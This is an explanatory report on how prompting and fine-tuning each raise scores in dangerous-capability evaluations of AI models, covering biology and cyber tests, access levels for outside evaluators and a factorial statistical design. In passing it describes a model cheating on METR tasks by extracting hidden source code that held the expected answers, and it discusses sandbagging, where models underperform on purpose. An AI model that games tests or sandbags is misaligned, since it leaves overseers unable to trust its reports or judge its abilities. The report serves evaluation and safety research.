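# Separating what prompting and fine-tuning contribute to measured capability in dangerous-domain evaluations

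## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and what prompting and fine-tuning change

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, most often through a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialist firms run them too. The results affect whether a model is released to the public and with what safeguards.

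Most of the models evaluated are large language models. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training, and it works by continuing a piece of text called the prompt. An evaluator can try to raise the model's score by writing a better prompt or by training the weights further, which is called fine-tuning. If the evaluator does both, the final score alone does not show how much each contributed.

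### A biology test and a cyber test

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology. Experts in the field wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one run in detail. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, and Reflection gave it the 107 questions (of 279) that need no image. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out every correct one and no incorrect one:

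Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, Ŝᵢ is the set that the model picked, and the bracket equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. A partly correct selection scores 0, as does a refusal. Guessing scores close to zero, since ten statements allow 1,024 different selections. Beam scored 52% over three runs, compared with 21.1% for human experts. This score measures knowledge and, as Reflection acknowledges, does not show whether a person with the model's help would get any further in a laboratory.

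Other question-and-answer tests require free-text answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) prefers open-ended questions because a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the wrong options. In a post on its methods, AISI describes answers of 100 to 400 words, which a second language model grades against guidance written by experts.

The usual cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a format from human hacking competitions in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. One of them provides a login page that asks for one-time passwords, along with its source files. The files contain a username and password, and a bug in the code lets an attacker skip the one-time password check. A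 model that exploits both weaknesses obtains the flag. A program scores the attempt 1 if the model submits the correct string and 0 otherwise.

Reflection ran Beam on 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular, a security-testing firm, with a limit of 1,000 commands per challenge. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and roughly half of the 21 medium ones, and it failed the single expert challenge. The best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50. This kind of grading can mislead even though it is objective. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that a conventional score counts a solve the same way whether the model exploited the system as intended, recalled a published solution or guessed.

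### From a score to a risk threshold

Companies compare such results with thresholds they set in advance. The thresholds are not percentages, so someone has to argue whether a test result shows that a model has reached one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds by what a model would enable people to do. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets.

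Developers often interpret test results cautiously and rarely apply a fixed rule. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cited capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out the higher "Critical" level for a newer model, based on test results and expert assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 treats the virology test as one input alongside expert red teaming, in which specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help. The company found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, and it applied the matching protections anyway.

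Reflection rates a model "Limited" if its release causes no material shift in risk compared with similar open-weight models. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the best of 13 models and about twice the 31% that already beats the median expert. Reflection still rated it Limited, in part because every other model in the comparison also beat the experts. A relative standard like this depends largely on the gap between models, which means little unless the evaluators put equal effort into each model.

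### Elicitation: a score belongs to a model and a method

Elicitation is work done on a trained model to get its best performance on a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines capability elicitation experiments as those designed to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training, to understand its capability profile. Latent abilities are already in the weights, but the prompts tried so far do not bring them out. The protocol's examples are prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent programs, and groups of model instances that criticise one another.

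Fine-tuning is missing from those examples, but it fits the definition, and researchers do count it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a paper on models that deliberately underperform, calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted method of recovering hidden capability. With fine-tuning added, the full list of methods is as follows.

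| Lever | What the evaluator changes | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The wording of the task, the answer format, advice on approach | No |
| Worked examples | Solved questions placed before the real one | No |
| Step-by-step reasoning | A request to write out the working before the answer | No |
| Tools | Access to a command line, a programming language, web search or specialist software | No |
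| Scaffold | The program that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns | No |
| Inference compute | Reasoning effort, number of attempts, limits on time and commands | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights, by training on example answers | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights, by training on graded attempts | Yes |

Prompting and fine-tuning can change a score substantially. AISI estimates that elicitation techniques can improve performance by as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. This equivalence is rough and will differ from task to task.

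Even a trivial detail of the method can change a model's score. In Reflection's biology tests, the instructions showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, and the scoring software then treated a clear selection as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring. Without that correction, the same weights with the same knowledge of virology would have scored lower.

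A more exact notation for a score is therefore S(w, p, c), where w is the weights, p is the prompt and c is all the other conditions, such as tools, scaffold, budget and grading. A score reported for "the model" leaves p and c unstated. Elicited capability is the score a model reaches under a stated method and amount of effort. The method need not aim for the maximum score. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls only for elicitation to a level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure.

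### What a prompt can change

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A prompt changes that text but not the model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation.

Instructions can make the task less ambiguous, specify the answer's format or suggest breaking a problem into parts. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, which show the model what a good answer looks like, including its length and level of detail. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results, because every token it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. Many recent models reason at length without being asked, because their developers trained them to, and the evaluator sets how much they reason through a "reasoning effort" control.

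Reflection made this choice very differently for biology and chemistry within one evaluation. For biology, the company ran every model at its highest reasoning effort and allowed about 65,000 tokens of output per call. For chemistry, it used a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions, ended each prompt with "Answer:" and recorded which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. Because this procedure leaves no room for written reasoning, Beam's 62.4% in chemistry measures immediate recall and could well understate what a user would get by letting the model reason first.

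Prompts also do not transfer reliably between models. AISI found that some models respond particularly well to worked examples while others are sensitive to temperature, which controls how random the output is, so it optimises its elicitation for each model separately. This report therefore distinguishes the default prompt, which is the plain task instructions, from the optimised prompt, which is the set of instructions and examples an evaluator finds by deliberately searching for a higher score, either by hand or by having another language model propose rewordings. The search needs different questions from those used for the final score. As AISI notes, putting the correct answer in the prompt would produce a score of 100% without showing how well the model answers unseen questions.

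### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects persist across later prompts. It also requires more access than prompting, which only requires being able to send the model text. To fine-tune a model, an evaluator needs either its weights or a service that does the training.

In supervised fine-tuning the evaluator collects tasks with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For a task x with an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces the loss

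L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives each token of the answer a high probability. The training examples may be few. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* set aside 400 questions from a general-knowledge test for supervision and tuning combined.

For reinforcement learning, the evaluator needs tasks and a way to grade attempts, but no example answers. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can therefore learn approaches that no person demonstrated. The grader must be hard to fool. Capture-the-flag challenges can be graded by checking the submitted flag, although a model could pass by guessing the flag or finding a leaked copy, whereas open-ended biology answers need an expert or a grading model.

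Both kinds of training can update all the weights or only a small number of parameters. The best-known method for training few parameters is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each table of weights W that it applies to and learns a correction, so the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This makes fine-tuning possible on modest hardware, but it also limits the changes that training can make. If training a small LoRA correction produces little improvement, that is only weak evidence that full fine-tuning would also produce little.

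### Scaffolds, tools and inference compute

A language model only produces text, so to attempt a capture-the-flag challenge it needs a scaffold, which passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps a record of what has happened. Zhang and colleagues tried four scaffolds on the two strongest models in their 2024 study. Compared with the standard version, a fuller terminal and web search improved the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worsened those of GPT-4o. Those models are long out of date, but the finding is a reason not to assume that one scaffold is best for all models.

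Reflection similarly admits that its cyber score is "a property of the harness as much as of the model", where "harness" means the scaffold and its settings. It used a general-purpose scaffold rather than one tuned for cybersecurity, and expected a stronger one to raise Beam's score, but not by enough to change its conclusion. Reflection did not publish a run with a stronger scaffold, so this expectation rests on judgement. Scaffolds also contain their own prompts, so an evaluator who swaps scaffolds usually changes the prompt too and cannot attribute the difference in score to tools alone.

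Inference compute is the computation used while the model is answering, rather than during training. The simplest way to use more of it is to give the model more attempts, and how the evaluator counts them can change the model's score and ranking. In one of Reflection's tests, the model had to design DNA sequences that evade screening by synthesis companies. Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt and ranked eleventh of 13 models. When only the best of three attempts at each task counted, it reached 51.6% and ranked fifth. The higher figure is the relevant one if a user could recognise the best attempt. A hacker knows at once when an exploit has worked, but a novice with three laboratory plans may be unable to tell which is best.

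### "Base", and what the developer has already done

The word "base" causes confusion in this field. A "base prompt" is a plain prompt with no optimisation, and "default prompt" is a clearer name for it. A "base model" normally means a pretrained-only model, one that has learned from a huge collection of documents to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Usage is inconsistent even within one document. Reflection has a section headed "Base Model Evaluations", a phrase that developers generally use for pretrained-only models, but it also lists a "base model only mode" for its safety tests, alongside modes with web search or adversarial instructions. In that list, "base model" appears to mean the finished model with nothing added.

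The distinction matters because the developer has usually fine-tuned a model heavily before an evaluator receives it. After pretraining Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, Reflection trained it further on selected data, then used supervised fine-tuning and four weeks of reinforcement learning with over 100 million attempts. It also trained a second version for safety and merged the two. The evaluator's starting weights are the result of all this training, and the tuned weights are the result of the evaluator's own additional training. If that additional training produces only a small gain, fine-tuning may still matter a lot to the capability, because the developer's fine-tuning may already have produced most of the gain.

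Two tests of what looks like the same model can also start from different weights. Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only version, trained to comply where the released version would refuse, because refusals had been lowering the results. If an outside evaluator had access only to the released version, the evaluator's scores would not be directly comparable with Anthropic's, even with an identical prompt.

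## Why evaluators separate the two contributions

The prompt gain is how much a model's score rises when the evaluator changes only the prompt, and the fine-tuning gain is how much it rises when the evaluator changes only the weights. Measuring the two gains separately takes more runs than measuring one final score. The extra runs are useful mainly because many people who can prompt a model have no way to train it.

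### Which actors can train the model

The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) explains that people can reach a closed model only through a controlled interface. This may be a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send the model text. Someone who wants a closed model's help with an attack can reword the request, build a scaffold and try many times, but must use the weights the company serves. Someone with a copy of the weights, from an open-weight release or a theft, can also train them.

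Some people fall between these two positions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers can fine-tune certain hosted models, such as GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, through an API. The relevant score therefore differs for each kind of actor.

| Actor | What the actor can change | Relevant score |
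|---|---|---|
| Casual user of a hosted model | The wording of the request | Starting weights, default prompt |
| Skilled user of a hosted model | Prompts, scaffold, number of attempts | Starting weights, optimised prompt |
| Customer of a hosted fine-tuning service | The above, plus the weights within the provider's rules | Weights tuned under those rules, optimised prompt |
| Holder of the weights, through open release or theft | Everything | Tuned weights, optimised prompt |

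An actor needs more than access to a model. AISI points out that malicious actors also differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their expertise in writing good prompts and judging the answers, and their computing resources. A novice who downloads an open-weight model may be unable to train it. In that case, the score for the starting weights is a better estimate of what that person could get from the model.

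*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a way to check whether a score applies to a particular actor. A red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for the real adversary, and its result is an upper limit for that adversary only if the team is at least as capable. The essay gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people, and more skilled ones, than all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined.

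A test designed to measure what one actor could do with a model can misstate what another could do. UK AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, over 122 runs. It allowed internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. The institute acknowledges that the public does not get the models in this form. The scores are therefore evidence of the models' underlying ability, but would overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them.

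### What safeguards can reach

A company that hosts a model can monitor prompts, filter answers, ban accounts and update its filters when people find new ways around them. It can't do any of this when someone runs a copy of the weights on their own computer. If a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation comes mostly from better prompts, the company needs stronger monitoring and filters. If it comes mostly from fine-tuning, the company needs to protect the weights from theft, restrict any fine-tuning service, and think carefully before releasing the weights.

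METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes the same distinction in its guidance on elicitation. If a company can strongly guarantee that nobody will steal the weights, fine-tuning is not a concern, but prompting still is. Many users will try many approaches on a widely used model, and evaluators find it hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve.

Developers can also build a safeguard into the weights, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this kind of filtering was effective and selective in open-weight biological models trained on protein data, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". An evaluator who tested only the starting weights would not have learned that the safeguard might not survive fine-tuning.

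Safeguards on hosted models can also improve after release. Redwood Research recommends that developers repeat their evaluations as scaffolds and training methods advance, and argues that a developer that keeps its model secure on its own servers can respond if the results show that the model has become dangerous. A company that has published the weights can also repeat the tests, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

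### How fast a gain spreads

Once someone publishes an effective prompt, anyone with access to the model can use it the same day. Fine-tuning requires suitable data, computing power and people who know how to train models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate the worst an attacker could do with them. It did not ask outside assessors to repeat the work, because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

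A forecaster could therefore expect a capability gain from prompting to reach many users quickly and a gain from fine-tuning to reach fewer people at first. This expectation is less reliable for open-weight models, because if one group pays for the training and uploads the tuned weights, everyone else can download them.

The company that hosts a model decides when users can fine-tune it. UK AISI lists the launch of a fine-tuning API among the changes that should prompt new tests after release, along with new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods. An evaluator who already knows the fine-tuning gain can estimate the effect of such a launch before it happens. AISI also suggests that elicitation experiments could be a way to predict, with few resources, what later models will do, since the next model may get the same score without the special effort that today's model needs.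 It describes this as promising and still under study.

### Bad instructions or a missing skill

A low score can mean that the model lacks a skill or that the instructions failed to bring it out. METR (2026) had trouble telling these explanations apart when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

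METR's estimate of the time horizon was about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

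The 11.3 hours may therefore be partly a result of the wording. If the instructions had ruled out the shortcut more clearly, the model might have found an honest solution to some of the tasks where it cheated. Rewording the instructions takes little work, so an evaluator can try it before any training. If the model then solves more tasks honestly, it already had the skill to solve them.

If no wording of the prompt helps, the evaluator still cannot conclude that the skill is missing. Redwood Research lists other reasons for poor performance. The model might underperform deliberately (called sandbagging), have a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate what a typical person would write instead of working out the best answer. A helpful-only model probably lacks the aversion, and evaluators can reuse it across many tests. Sandbagging confined to a few important tasks might survive helpful-only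 training, in which case the evaluator may need to fine-tune on the specific capability.

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a skill the model has. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training a model to copy human solutions could move it away from a method that suits it better. So a low score after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill than it first appears.

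### The objection that only the maximum matters

Someone deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold might see no need to separate the two contributions. If the question is whether the model could enable serious harm, the evaluator should combine the best prompt with the best fine-tuning and report the joint score, because a lower score from a weaker method does not make the model safer. Evaluators are also short of time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had eight days to test GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. Runs used to separate the gains leave fewer runs for raising the maximum score.

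The reply is that "best" depends on the actor. In the notation S(w, p, c), for weights, prompt and other conditions, the best score for actor a is

B(a) = max S(w, p, c), over the combinations that a can obtain

A user of a hosted model cannot change w, but someone who holds the weights can. Suppose that two models both reach a joint score of 60% on a cyber test, and that the company treats 50% as dangerous. With an optimised prompt alone, model A scores 55% and model B scores 25%. If the company hosts both, skilled users can already reach a dangerous score with model A, but not with model B unless they can train or steal the weights. Better filters would help with model A, while the priority for model B is protecting the weights. The company cannot choose between these measures from the joint score alone, because it is the same for both models.

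A cautious company could treat both models as dangerous anyway, reasoning that theft is always possible. This is reasonable if its security is weak, but it can overestimate dangerous capability, which Charnock and colleagues count as an error alongside missing a danger. An overestimate can keep a useful model from people who could not have misused it.

The formula also shows when the objection is right. If every combination available to one actor is also available to a second, the first actor's best score cannot exceed the second's. So if elicitation was thorough and the joint score is well below the threshold, every actor's best score is below it too. The separate scores matter when the joint score is near or above the threshold.

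The objection also holds for an open-weight release. Some people who download the model will be able to train it, and the company cannot choose who they are. The release decision should therefore rest on the joint score, and OpenAI followed this reasoning when it fine-tuned gpt-oss before release. Even this score may be too low. As Redwood Research notes, no developer can assemble a red team that matches the whole machine-learning research community, and the community's methods will keep improving after the release, which is one argument for a safety margin.

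### What access outside evaluators need, and what they get

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts can measure the prompt gain but cannot fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues describe this limit in a taxonomy of evaluator access that covers model access, information about the model and time for testing. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The last column below shows how these levels apply to the two gains.

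| Level | Access to the model | What the evaluator can measure |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Sending prompts, including to helpful-only versions and earlier checkpoints (saved versions from training); reading the model's reasoning; turning filters on or off | The prompt gain, on weights that the company supplies |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model selects tokens, and the probabilities of output tokens | The prompt gain and the fine-tuning gain |
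| AL3, "white-box" | Adds full access to internal states and fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Both gains, with a wider choice of training methods |

At AL1, an evaluator can compare the released model with a helpful-only version. This comparison shows the effect of training that the developer chose, but not how far training on the dangerous task itself would raise the score. Charnock and colleagues add that results from prompts alone depend on the elicitation techniques used, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. They consider fine-tuning a more reliable way to estimate an upper limit.

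They wrote the taxonomy partly to interpret the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They read the Code as requiring at least AL1, so a company could comply without letting outside evaluators fine-tune anything. They argue that companies could feasibly provide AL2. Leaked training data or methods for bypassing safeguards could help attackers, but an API can let evaluators fine-tune a model while the weights stay on the company's servers. Evaluators would also need time to use this access. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside teams have often had about a week.

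Published accounts suggest that most outside evaluators remain at AL1. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight AI companies and recorded the deepest access that four of them had given outsiders. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had offered API access to a helpful-only or pretrained-only model, and Google DeepMind had offered its model with the safety filters disabled. The comparison lists no fine-tuning access for any company. In June 2026, METR received API access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning. Fine-tuning is not listed as part of that access either.

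Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for fine-tuning access as a minimum, and for outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as a company's own testers unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. Apollo was writing about tests for loss of control over AI systems, but the same access would let an evaluator measure how much fine-tuning raises a model's capability in biology or cybersecurity.

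By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, according to industry comments in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. This access could in principle include training models, although the comments do not describe any fine-tuning. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that offer checkpoints, source code, training data and computing power, depending on the assessment, but do not mention fine-tuning. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, not biological or cyber capability. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had said outside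 experimenters should ideally have access comparable to an employee's, including training code.

Outsiders without fine-tuning access can still review a developer's own experiments. For gpt-oss, OpenAI shared test transcripts and details of its fine-tuning with outside assessors over several weeks and changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations. The assessors could criticise the method and the evidence, but the tuned scores were still OpenAI's own measurements.

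## The four-cell comparison of prompts and weights

An evaluator who can both prompt a model and train it can measure what prompting and fine-tuning each contribute by testing two prompts with each of two sets of weights, four combinations in all. Medical researchers use the same design, a 2 × 2 factorial trial, to study two treatments at once. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) describes the four groups of patients, which receive treatment A alone, treatment B alone, both or neither. In a capability evaluation, the optimised prompt is treatment A and fine-tuning is treatment B.

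### The four scores and the gains between them

Let Y(prompt, weights) be the score for one combination. This is the earlier S(w, p, c) with the other conditions, c, held fixed across all four cells. The scores below are invented, for an imaginary test whose answers a program marks right or wrong.

| | Starting weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 20% | 50% |
| Optimised prompt | 45% | 60% |

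In the formulas, 0 stands for the default prompt or the starting weights, and 1 for the optimised prompt or the tuned weights. The first digit refers to the prompt and the second to the weights.

| Quantity | Formula | Example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt gain at the starting weights | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 45 − 20 = 25 |
| Prompt gain at the tuned weights | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Fine-tuning gain under the default prompt | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 50 − 20 = 30 |
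| Fine-tuning gain under the optimised prompt | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | 60 − 45 = 15 |
| Joint gain | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Interaction | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) | 60 − 45 − 50 + 20 = −15 |

The interaction is the joint gain minus the two gains measured from the starting point: 40 − 25 − 30 = −15. It also equals the prompt's gain with fine-tuning minus its gain without (10 − 25), or fine-tuning's gain with the prompt minus its gain without (15 − 30). A negative interaction means that the gains overlap. Together, the prompt and the training add 40 points, although their separate gains sum to 55. A positive interaction would mean that each helps more when the other is present. The four scores do not determine how to credit the 15 overlapping points.

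"The prompt gain" is therefore ambiguous, since it could be 25 points or 10. Kahan and colleagues ask trial authors to state whether a treatment's effect applies with or without the other treatment, and the same rule suits evaluations. Better prompts add 25 points for a customer who cannot change a hosted model's weights, but only 10 for someone who has already trained a copy.

Trial researchers often estimate one treatment's effect by averaging over the other treatment, which makes full use of a limited number of patients. Here, averaging the prompt gain over the starting and tuned weights gives 17.5 points. But each actor has only one of these sets of weights, so the average doesn't describe any actor's situation. Kahan and colleagues make a similar criticism of averaged effects in medicine. They also advise against using a test for interaction to choose the analysis, because this can bias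 the result. An evaluator should decide which gains to report before seeing the scores.

Evaluators also need to choose the unit of measurement in advance. If the four scores were 20%, 40%, 40% and 60%, the prompt would add 20 points with either set of weights, and the interaction would be zero. As a ratio, though, the prompt would double the score at the starting weights and multiply it by only 1.5 at the tuned weights. In the running example the gains overlap on both scales, since the prompt multiplies the score by 2.25 in one column and by 1.2 in the other.

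### Why an interaction is harder to estimate than a gain

Another set of questions of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool and measures the resulting uncertainty with a standard error. For a score s on n independent questions marked right or wrong, the formula is

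SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 200 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

When the evaluator compares cells that each have their own questions, the squared standard errors add up. The prompt gain at the starting weights uses two cells, so its standard error is √(2.8² + 3.5²), or about 4.5 points. The interaction uses all four:

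SE = √(2.8² + 3.5² + 3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 6.7 points

The interval for the prompt gain runs from about 16 to 34 points, so the prompt clearly helps. The interval for the interaction runs from −28 to −2, so it barely excludes zero, and the overlap could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

The interaction is harder to estimate than a gain, partly because it combines the noise of four scores instead of two and partly because it tends to be smaller. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post, explains a well-known rule of thumb that accounts for both problems. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an effect averaged over both groups. If the interaction is also half as large as that effect, it is four times smaller relative to its noise, so estimating it with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as much data. The factor depends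 on the assumed sizes. In the running example, measuring the interaction as precisely, relative to its size, as the 25-point prompt gain would take about six times as many questions, or around 1,200 per cell.

Dangerous-capability tests are often much smaller than this. Suppose the same four scores came from 107 questions per cell, the number that Reflection used from the Virology Capabilities Test. The prompt gain would be 25 ± 12 points with the starting weights and 10 ± 13 with the tuned weights. The evaluator might see that only the first gain is statistically significant and conclude that the prompt stops working after fine-tuning. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes this as a common mistake, because two effects do not necessarily differ when one is significant and the other is not. The interaction would be −15 ± 18 points, so these data could not rule out that the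 prompt helps both sets of weights equally.

A statistically significant interaction from a small test can also mislead. The same post on sample sizes describes a study with only a 10% chance of detecting the true interaction. Estimates that reach significance in such a study are on average more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can be significant. An evaluator with 200 independent questions per cell would have roughly the same chance of detection, and similar exaggeration, if the true interaction were −5 points. If it were −15 points, the evaluator would detect it about six times in ten, and would need about 310 questions per cell to detect it eight times in ten.

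### Scoring every cell on the same questions

A patient in a factorial trial belongs to only one group, but an evaluator can ask the same questions in all four cells, which removes some of the noise. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, all four scores rise, and most of that effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another.

The calculation starts from the individual questions. For question i, scored 1 or 0 in each cell, the evaluator computes

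dᵢ = yᵢ(1,1) − yᵢ(1,0) − yᵢ(0,1) + yᵢ(0,0)

The average of the dᵢ is the interaction, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Miller recommends this question-by-question method for comparing two models, and it extends to four cells. It reduces the standard error more when the same questions tend to be hard in all four cells. If scores in each pair of cells had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in the running example would fall from 6.7 to 5.6 points, and the interval would run from about −26 to −4.

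*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces the second kind. Miller works out an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question instead of one cut the variance (the squared standard error) of the score by a third, and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds. The evaluator should average the answers to each question first, because counting four answers to 200 questions as 800 independent results would make the score look more precise than it is.

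Related questions cause a similar problem. For example, a model may get several questions about one laboratory procedure all right or all wrong. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for these groups made the standard error about three times as large. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a statistical model for more than two sets of scores on the same questions, including grouped questions. An evaluator could fit this model to all four cells at once.

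None of these standard errors includes chance variation in the prompt search or the fine-tuning. A second fine-tuning run with a different random seed produces different weights, and a second prompt search may find a different prompt. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, average three runs with different seeds for this reason. An evaluator who runs each only once measures one prompt and one set of tuned weights, and another team that follows the same method could get noticeably different gains.

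### Reusing the prompt or searching again

The evaluator finds the optimised prompt by searching with the starting weights. For the fourth cell, they can either reuse that prompt with the tuned weights or run a new search with the tuned weights.

Reusing the prompt keeps the design simple, because the same two prompts appear in both columns. The prompt gain at the tuned weights then shows whether that prompt still helps after training. Searching for a new prompt that suits the tuned weights shows how high a score someone who has them could reach. Suppose that the 60% in the example came from the reused prompt and that a new search raised it to 66%. The joint gain would rise from 40 to 46 points and the interaction would shrink from −15 to −9, without any change in the weights.

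Prompts suit some models better than others, so a prompt may help a model and its fine-tuned copy by different amounts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compared eight models on chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started behind Luna and Muse but overtook both after each model had its own prompt search. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that optimising prompts separately for each model changed the rankings. But that study did not test whether one model's optimised prompt helps another, and neither study compared a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself.

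Soylu and colleagues compared the two orders of combining prompt optimisation and fine-tuning, and one of their results shows how much the order can matter. They asked Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to identify species of iris from measurements of the flowers. It scored 26.0% with neither method, 57.3% with an optimised prompt and 29.3% with tuned weights. When they optimised the prompt first and then tuned the weights, it scored 30.7%. When they tuned the weights first and then searched for a prompt that suited them, it scored 66.7%. The interaction is therefore about −30 points when the prompt is optimised first and about +6 when the weights are tuned first.

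This is an extreme case from a test set of only 50 flowers, and the two orders also used different training data. The result still shows that labeling a cell "both" does not fully describe it. It also matters which prompt produced each final score, because if the 30.7% came from the plain prompt, it would belong with the similar score for tuned weights alone.

As a general rule, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends holding prompts constant to test whether a specific prompt works better, and adapting them to find out what a model can do. If the budget allows, an evaluator can do both and add a fifth cell, reporting results for the reused prompt and the newly found one side by side. The new search should be the same length as the first. Otherwise, the tuned weights may look better only because the evaluator tried more prompts on them.

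### Matching effort in both arms

A 25-point gain from prompting can be usefully compared with a 30-point gain from fine-tuning only if the evaluator put similar effort into each. If the evaluator spent an afternoon trying 20 prompts and a month training on thousands of graded answers, the gap between the two gains would mostly reflect the difference in effort.

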